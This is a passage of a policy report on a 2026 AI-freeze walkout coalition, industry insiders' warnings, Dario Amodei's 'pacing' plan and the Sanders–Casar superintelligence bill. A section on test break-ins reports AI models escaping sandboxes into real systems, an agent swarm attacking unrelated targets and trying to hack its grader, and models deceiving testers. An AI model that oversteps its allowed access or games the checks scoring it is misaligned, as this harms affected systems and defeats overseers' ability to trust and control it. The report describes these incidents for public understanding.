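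Critics question the alliance's sincerity. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that some people honestly fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. Evitable does test its messages, and Irreplaceable's plan for 2026 uses electric bills as an issue to recruit people and leaves catastrophic risk until 2029. Still, every serious political campaign tests its messages, and Irreplaceable puts existential risk on its home page. The criticism would be fair if a group hid its main purpose or spread claims it didn't believe.

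Irreplaceable exaggerates on its home page, which says technology executives openly admit that they are building a doomsday machine and don't care as long as the money comes in. Several have admitted that the danger is real, but the group's own walkout page quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that "we must slow the pace." That is hard to reconcile with not caring, even if one doubts that he will act on it.

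### A progressive coalition in search of a broad public

Irreplaceable speaks for "everyday Americans" and illustrates its plan with a photograph of children playing flag football, but its partners are much less politically varied. The Sunrise Movement wants to "force Donald Trump out of power," the Women's March began as a protest against him in 2017, and Schools Drop ICE opposes his immigration policy. A Republican who is worried about AI might fully agree with the walkout's demand and still feel out of place at the rally.

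The Miami Herald described a growing movement of parents' groups, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists. A musician in Boise, Idaho, and his wife, a school band teacher, founded a local group to call for AI laws after he discovered that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. In Wolcott, Indiana, two farmers learned that a data center was planned 300 yards from their home. They feared for the local aquifers and campaigned to remove three county officials who had backed the project. None of the four had been active in politics before.

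Opponents are ready to label such campaigns left-wing regardless of who joins them. Curtis (2026) made the charge in the conservative outlet Townhall a month before Irreplaceable's launch, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Irreplaceable would be an easier target because its partner list is public. One partner, Humans in Control, calls itself cross-partisan and plans to question candidates of every party, but it can't do much alone about the coalition's overall image.

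Another alliance, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March, has organizational backers on both the left and the right, including the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. According to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, its individual signers include Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; Ralph Nader; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Signing the declaration takes a few minutes and doesn't commit anyone to working with the other signers.

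On September 15, Bannon, Sanders, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler, and Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers shared a stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Amy Kremer, whose organization held the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, also attended. These names come from the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile account that calls the event a "red-brown alliance," meaning one between socialists and fascists.

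The article also objects to the teachers' union taking money from AI companies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying $23 million over five years for the union's AI academy, and Weingarten presented a safety agreement between the academy and Microsoft in the same week as the Assembly or shortly before it. The concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the site's politics, because the union could lose funding for its members' training if it fights the companies.

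Also on September 15 in Washington, more than 50 organizations announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment and philanthropy as well as movement-building. Despite its similar name, the coalition had little in common with a street protest. Its co-founders include Frank McCourt, the billionaire behind Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It wants to coordinate policy work, bring together countries other than the United States and China, and design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair," an aim that requires continued AI development.

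Irreplaceable's narrower politics have a practical advantage. Sunrise and the other youth groups can ask students to leave class on a given Tuesday, whereas the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has no campus chapters. Bannon has a large audience, but most of the 22 partners would not have accepted him as a speaker. If Irreplaceable wants 60 votes in the Senate, it will eventually have to win over some of the people who listen to him.

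## September 2026: warnings from inside the AI companies

A few weeks after Irreplaceable's launch, people inside the AI companies began saying in public much of what the group's safety partners had said for years. Irreplaceable later put seven short quotations on its walkout page, dated from September 3 to September 14. Two are from Senators Bernie Sanders, who was announcing the bill he had proposed with Greg Casar, and Chris Murphy of Connecticut. The other five are from people at OpenAI or Anthropic, one of whom had just resigned. Employees of AI companies had already petitioned the government in July.

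### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, and try to run these tests in environments isolated from real systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had got out of such environments and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

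Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explains that testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic was responsible for that mistake, but it also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

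The OpenAI case caused the most alarm. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Better-sealed test environments would prevent many such break-ins, but they would not change how a model behaves once it escapes.

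### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the replies

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives." Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

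As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. That is close to Irreplaceable's demand for a say, although Coxon's subject was superintelligence, not chatbots in schools or hospitals.

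Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. Irreplaceable dates the post to September 8 and Stanciuc to September 9, perhaps because of the time difference between California and Europe.

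The percentage got the most attention, but it is one person's judgment, and nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a number. Hubinger's next remark is better evidence because it concerns work he knows firsthand. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about the danger and about the competition that keeps the companies developing AI, but they disagreed about whether a worried researcher does more good by staying at an AI company.

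The Straits Times' article on the resignation, *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), noted that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension," but it did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about Coxon.

Politicians responded within a day. Sanders agreed with Coxon. On September 9 Senator Murphy urged people to read a post, very probably Coxon's, and said the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first" and that the problem "can easily be solved." A law could certainly stop American companies, but in his short post Murphy did not mention the votes needed to pass one or the companies outside American law.

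On September 10 Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote, "i think ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down." He gave no argument in the sentence that Irreplaceable quotes. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and Coxon had just left it, so Gao's statement mattered mainly because it showed that the worry was not limited to one company's staff. Still, three researchers are a tiny sample of the thousands of people who work at the two companies.

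### Amodei's plan for "pacing"

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, September 12. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Amodei wrote it in a personal capacity, though he used it to announce a new commitment by his company.

Amodei wants to slow the rate at which AI models become more capable, which is neither a freeze nor a pause as this report uses those terms. He says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would keep building better models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

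Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and says that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all."

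His other reason is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident supports only part of this forecast. It showed that agents could cooperate in attacks nobody had asked for, but the forecast also depends heavily on how quickly their abilities grow and whether defenders keep up. Amodei notes that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and wants every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

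Amodei then explains why he supports a slowdown now when he thought the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues that nobody would have known how to use the extra time then. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if companies spent even an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

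PauseAI and the signers of the 2023 letter could answer that the time would have had uses other than experiments. Governments could have spent three years writing laws and agreeing on inspections, which Amodei's plan now lacks. He partly concedes this when he says that slowing down would also give the public more time to deliberate, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

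His plan has three steps, and somebody different decides at each:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how models are trained as well as how they turn out. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
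2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, since it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

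The steps need not happen strictly in order, but Anthropic could take only the first on its own. That step covers inspection. An evaluator inside the company could report that a model was advancing dangerously fast without having any authority to slow it down. The second step, which would limit progress, required agreement from OpenAI, Google and the others. Amodei's position partly resembled the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had demanded in March and July, because the slowdown depended on rivals joining in. But he asked rivals for less and did not promise to stop if they agreed.

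### The limit set by China

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and that even if they escaped disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

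He also wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside the country (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). These requests follow from the rule because the American lead should grow if China has fewer chips, which would give the companies more time to spend on safety.

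The same requests make the third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with countries that are trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay within two days. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country may have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers, and a lead of a few months might not win a war. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI could escape everyone's control while assuming that in Chinese hands it would obey the state. Amodei does allow for both outcomes, since he expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks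 too. Bauschard's question about the size of the lead is harder to answer, and Amodei's plan depends on it. If the lead is three months, the rule allows a slowdown of about three months, well short of the year or two that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk.

### Where Altman agreed and where he did not

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared, writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Elon Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right" (both quoted in Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that development should be slower, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. President Trump disagreed and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

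None of these replies set a limit. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) said it was unclear how far the companies would go. Gibson reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, and that Altman told employees the company was considering slowing development. A company that delays a launch can still train the model's successor.

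The Altman quotation on the walkout page comes from a longer post of September 14, not from this first reply. In that post he described two ways AI progress could go very badly. The first, which Irreplaceable quotes, was that people could lose control of the future to AI. Altman wanted safety techniques to stay ahead of the models' capabilities. The second danger was that one person, company or country could gain enormous power from AI and might use it "to impress their worldview onto everyone else." *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he saw a "narrow middle path" between the two. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also welcomed a federal safety framework.

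Altman's disagreement with Amodei begins with the second danger, the concentration of power. A slowdown that left the best models with a few approved companies might reduce the risk of losing control but concentrate power further. In an interview that Politico published on October 4, Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic (repeated in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, 2026). He argued that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for AI's benefits and wide public access to it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that a gap on regulation also remained.

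The harms Altman had in mind in the interview included misuse, scams and hacks, according to Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Critics could easily take the interview as a retreat from his September statements, but one can accept more scams in exchange for a useful technology and still refuse to accept a risk of extinction. Altman did not say how much slower OpenAI should go to avoid the larger risk.

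### Sincerity and self-interest

Many people distrusted the executives' warnings. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, Fight for the Future advised people to take the danger seriously without trusting those who warned of it. Common Dreams published the *Statement* (2026) with an introduction that described the heads of the companies as calling for a "pause," which is more than Amodei had asked for.

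Some skeptics went further and thought the danger itself was a sales pitch. The blogger Scott Alexander answered them on October 15, five days before the walkouts, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He separates three versions of the suspicion: that the companies are advertising their products' power, distracting the public from present harms, or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that only a few large, well-connected companies could satisfy.

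Alexander calls all three clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

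The survey makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear, although it doesn't prove that the researchers are right, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer it. Coxon's warning is even harder to explain as marketing. He denied that it was a "marketing stunt," and he made it while leaving the industry and telling the public that his employer was reckless.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially through a company that was, in his view, winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alexander's evidence does not address this objection. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf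 (2026) remarks that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

Karpf also attacks the comparison between embedded evaluators and banking supervisors, which Amodei uses to defend his first step. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can seriously penalize banks that ignore them. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other companies, which partly answers the objection, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for legislation. In September, though, Anthropic's use of outside evaluators was voluntary.

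*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both governments and AI companies, so the decision would not be left to national governments either. The public would have a more direct say than under Amodei's plan, but the assembly, like METR, would have difficulty making companies obey it.

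### From the warnings to the walkout

Irreplaceable tied its call for October 20 to these statements. "The people building AI say it could kill us all," it wrote on the walkout page, below the quotations. It accused the companies of racing ahead anyway and "betting that we stay quiet." The quotations were useful to a group with little technical standing of its own, because a skeptical student could check what Hubinger or Altman had written without trusting an activist.

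The version of the walkout page with all seven quotations can't be older than September 14, when Altman published the post it quotes. By October 13 the MIT workshop was recruiting people to organize a walkout. The call therefore probably went out between mid-September and early October, unless Irreplaceable announced the date first and added the quotations later. That timing suggests the warnings encouraged the group to act, but the group also cited the Sanders–Casar bill, which came before all of the warnings.

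Irreplaceable accurately quoted Amodei's sentence about slowing the pace but left out the next one, in which he assures readers that "progress will still seem fast."

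## What the freeze demand says, and how it differs from earlier calls

Irreplaceable put two links at the top of its walkout page, one for joining the walkout and one that read "Sign the demand: Freeze AI Now." On the page, Irreplaceable writes that it is building a movement to freeze AI and that the people should determine AI's future instead of big tech's chief executives, but it does not specify exactly what would have to stop.

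The notice for the MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, comes closer to stating terms. It calls for a plan on safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Its writers were recruiting for a campus event and may have been paraphrasing, so the wording is good evidence of what students agreed to help with but weaker evidence of what Irreplaceable would have accepted from Congress.

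### What would stop, and who would stop it

Taken literally, "AI development" includes a hospital's work on better software for reading X-rays as well as OpenAI's next model, though the organizers probably didn't mean to stop the hospital's work. Athol Daily News wrote of a freeze on frontier AI, which would apply to only a handful of companies. KQED described a freeze on "rapid" AI development, which could even allow those companies to continue more slowly, roughly as Dario Amodei had proposed in September.

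None of these versions sets a limit on compute or capability. They also leave open whether "development" includes building data centers, publishing research or further training a model that the public already uses. The last question matters because companies often improve a model considerably after the first and largest stage of training, so a freeze on new models alone would still let them improve existing ones.

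The protesters expected government to impose the freeze. KQED reported that they wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully, and the Boston organizers asked for a national freeze. That implies a federal law, though neither the walkout page nor the MIT notice names a bill to carry it out or an agency to enforce it. Irreplaceable links to the Sanders–Casar announcement, but only as the source of a quotation from Sanders.

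The nuclear freeze campaign's demand was much more exact. In its founding text, written in 1980, the defense analyst Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant to deliver them. People could chant "freeze" in Central Park because her text had already defined the word for diplomats. Lovely (2026) also looked to that movement for lessons about AI in *Freeze AI!*, an article in *The Nation* on September 25, the same month Irreplaceable made the comparison.

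### What would end the freeze

Under the MIT wording, the freeze ends when "a plan is established." This doesn't require a law, let alone one that works, so a government could claim to have met the condition by issuing a document. The Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan in July 2025, though that was obviously not what the organizers had in mind. The notice doesn't specify who would write the plan or who would judge whether it was good enough.

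The plan has to cover safety, public oversight and shared benefits, so the freeze would last until all three were settled. Suppose Congress created a strong safety regulator in one year but needed five to agree on how to share AI's profits. Companies would have to wait four more years, even if the regulator thought their next models were harmless. The organizers might welcome the delay because it would pressure Congress and the companies to settle the economic question. A person who joined the campaign only out of fear of extinction might see no reason for it.

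The conditions don't mention climate, although Irreplaceable's walkout page accuses AI companies of wrecking the climate, stealing people's work, destroying jobs and surveilling communities, and several of its partners are environmental groups. A plan for "shared benefits" could perhaps include cheaper electricity, and "public oversight" could include data center permits, but the organizers left their partners to infer this.

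### The policies behind the slogan

Irreplaceable's home page explains "a say, a stake and a slowdown" in only about a sentence each. The slowdown is meant to prevent AI systems "that pose existential risks to humans and the planet."

That would forbid one class of systems and let companies build everything else as fast as they liked, so it isn't really a slowdown. It is also narrower than the October demand, because a company could improve its chatbot every month without creating an existential risk. Someone who supported the home page's aims could reasonably have opposed a freeze on all AI development.

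Irreplaceable attached no concrete policy to any of its three aims there. To give people a say, it could have called for federal legislation, local votes on data centers, union contracts or a citizens' assembly like the one Hélène Landemore proposed. Each would give power to different people. A union contract might let nurses refuse a hospital's AI software, but it would give their patients no vote.

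A stake could mean higher taxes, better unemployment pay or public ownership. Sanders had already drafted a bill for public ownership in June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The findings in the bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, call AI a public resource whose wealth the public should share.

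The payments look feasible if the $7 trillion figure is right. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 340 million people would take $340 billion, or roughly 5% of the fund. But the shares are valuable because investors expect the companies to keep producing better models. A long freeze would probably lower the share price and with it the value of the public's stake, and a public that owned half of these companies would have a financial reason to want the freeze to end. Irreplaceable asked for both public ownership and a freeze without explaining how to reconcile them.

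### Earlier calls: 2023 to early 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had a narrower target. Its signers called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the full letter, in which the signers also state that they are not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

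The labs were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, who would also audit them. The signers wanted the protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," a standard from criminal trials that nobody knew how to apply to a language model. They also didn't define "powerful," as Fortune (2023) noted, though at the time more powerful models tended to be larger and to need more chips for training. Because the pause was to last "at least" six months, its end date was open to interpretation. A lab could have resumed after six months, or a signer could have argued that the pause had to continue until the protocols were ready.

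The letter's reasons were broader than its demand. The signers asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," and argued that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders." They also wanted governments to build institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption from AI. Much of Irreplaceable's case had therefore been made three and a half years before the walkout. But in 2023, labs could have ended the pause even if no one had done anything about jobs.

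In October 2025 the institute organized the one-sentence Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories. They included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

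The statement makes public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban, so it is the clearest forerunner of the "say" in Irreplaceable's demand. It doesn't specify how to measure buy-in, and a referendum, an act of Congress and a favorable poll would set very different standards. The ban covers only superintelligence, which probably helped the statement attract people who disagreed about present-day AI.

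Stop the AI Race addressed its 2026 demand for a conditional pause to a few chief executives. It asked nothing of Congress and gave the public no part in deciding when the work could resume. The employees who petitioned the US government in July made an even weaker demand. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes their request for the government's help building a slowdown plan, which would be useful even to someone who thought it was too early to slow down.

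### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and released it on September 23, four weeks before the walkout. The ban would be permanent, unlike the pause on other advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The sponsors presented the bill partly as a way to make companies keep their word. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model became too capable for their safeguards, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic had dropped its version in February. The companies would have decided for themselves when their promises applied, but under the bill the government would decide.

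#### Two definitions of superintelligence

The definition changed in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar first summarized it, would have banned any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day they published the summary, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban would arguably have covered a product already on the market.

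*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the later text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so matching people is no longer enough. The text also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whether or not anyone intends to use it that way.

This is still well below the usual meaning of the word, which takes the best humans as its standard. A court would also have to decide which humans to compare a model with, because it might beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to specialists in each of them.

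Another provision might apply to current models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading would ban some of them. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for. This difference could determine whether a company has to withdraw a model or only report on it.

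#### The pause and its threshold

The pause applies to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, that is, ten trillion trillion individual calculations. A company can estimate this number before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the total is about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these by six gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, almost four times the bill's threshold. So the pause would cover models well behind the frontier of 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks, while California's 2025 law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>.

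A compute threshold is useful because inspectors can apply it before a model exists, whereas the ban on superintelligence depends on abilities that may only show up in testing. But as training methods improve, a company could eventually train a more dangerous model with fewer operations and stay under the limit. The bill would then cover the model only if it met the other definitions.

The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill sets no end date. Federal departments nearly always have vacancies, so someone would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a well-staffed regulator.

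After the pause, companies would still need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. A board of experts would advise the department on technical matters. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs.

#### Enforcement

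The department would monitor frontier systems from development to use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defeating a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which usually means a government forces a company to dissolve. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

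American law would not stop a laboratory in China, and Casar acknowledged that some people objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but it gave protesters a detailed proposal for how the federal government could stop frontier development, which earlier campaigns had lacked.

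### May a company train its next model?

The demands are easier to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose that in October 2026 a frontier company wants to start training a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice as many as it used for its last one. It expects the new model to be somewhat better at programming and science, but nowhere near superintelligence.

| Proposal | Who must act | What stops | For how long | What lifts the stop | How it is checked | Economic demands |
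|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI labs, or governments if labs don't act | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time; joint safety protocols by implication | Publicly and verifiably, with no method given | Help with disruption, but not as a condition |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Unnamed; governments by implication | Developing superintelligence | No fixed limit | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified | None |
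| Conditional pause, 2026 | Heads of the leading AI companies | Developing more capable AI, once all agree | Not specified | Not specified | Companies must find each other's promises credible | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Congress, then a new department | Superintelligence; work on systems at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Ban: permanently. Pause: no fixed limit | Pause only: a staffed department with clear rules | Federal monitoring and review, backed by prison terms | None among its main provisions |
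| Freeze, October 20, 2026 | Government, probably Congress | "AI development" | No fixed limit | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits | Not specified | Shared benefits, as a condition |

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter never happened, but it would have restricted companies differently depending on how advanced their models were. OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-4, while a smaller rival could have doubled its compute as long as the resulting model stayed below GPT-4's level. By October 2026 every frontier company was far past that level, so the letter's limit would block the new model if anyone still applied it.

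The Superintelligence Statement allows the company to go ahead, which shows the statement's main weakness as a guide to action. The company could double its compute again the next year and the year after, each time honestly expecting only a modest improvement. One of those models might turn out to be superintelligent, and the statement gives no way to tell in advance which step is the last one allowed.

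The conditional pause lets a company start training as long as any other leading company is still training. If all the others credibly stopped, a chief executive who had made the promise would have to cancel the company's training run. A company that had already finished its new model might find it much easier to stop than a rival that was halfway through, so the companies would probably have argued about the date of the pause.

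The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest on this case. The run would use 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, forty times the bill's threshold, so the company could not start it until the department was operating. It would then need a charter and have to submit its plan. Splitting the work into stages probably wouldn't help, because the bill counts the operations used to train a system, and the department would have good reason to add the stages together.

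The October freeze would almost certainly forbid the company from training a stronger frontier model, since that is what the protesters most clearly wanted to stop. But the company could exploit the missing definitions by improving its last model with further training and calling the result an update, or by finishing a run it had started before the freeze. The protesters would surely object, but they had written no rule that covered either case.

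Checking compliance takes more technical work than any other part of a stop, and of these five only the bill assigns it to a specific body. A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes much further, and a freeze would eventually need something similar. The treaty proposes limits on the compute used for training and would have countries track AI chips and verify how their owners use them, so that governments that distrust one another could still check each other's compliance.

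### Conditions beyond safety

Most of the October demand was older than Irreplaceable. The call to stop frontier development and the complaint about unelected technology executives both dated from 2023, and the Superintelligence Statement had made public support a condition in 2025. In March 2026, unions and groups worried about existential risk had both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

Even the idea of making AI companies wait for more than safety rules had a recent precedent. On March 25, 2026, Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026), that would have halted construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers, including threats to working families' well-being, privacy and civil rights as well as to humanity's future. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing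 it. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI," though it would have stopped only construction.

Irreplaceable's coalition went further in two respects. It demanded a freeze on AI development itself, and the freeze would last until the country had a plan for sharing AI's gains and protecting people from its harms. None of the other four proposals in the table requires such a plan before work resumes. Sanders had one bill for sharing the gains and another for pausing development, but the pause would end whether or not the bill for sharing the gains passed. The freeze combined the two aims, so a nurse worried about her job and a student worried about extinction could make the same demand.

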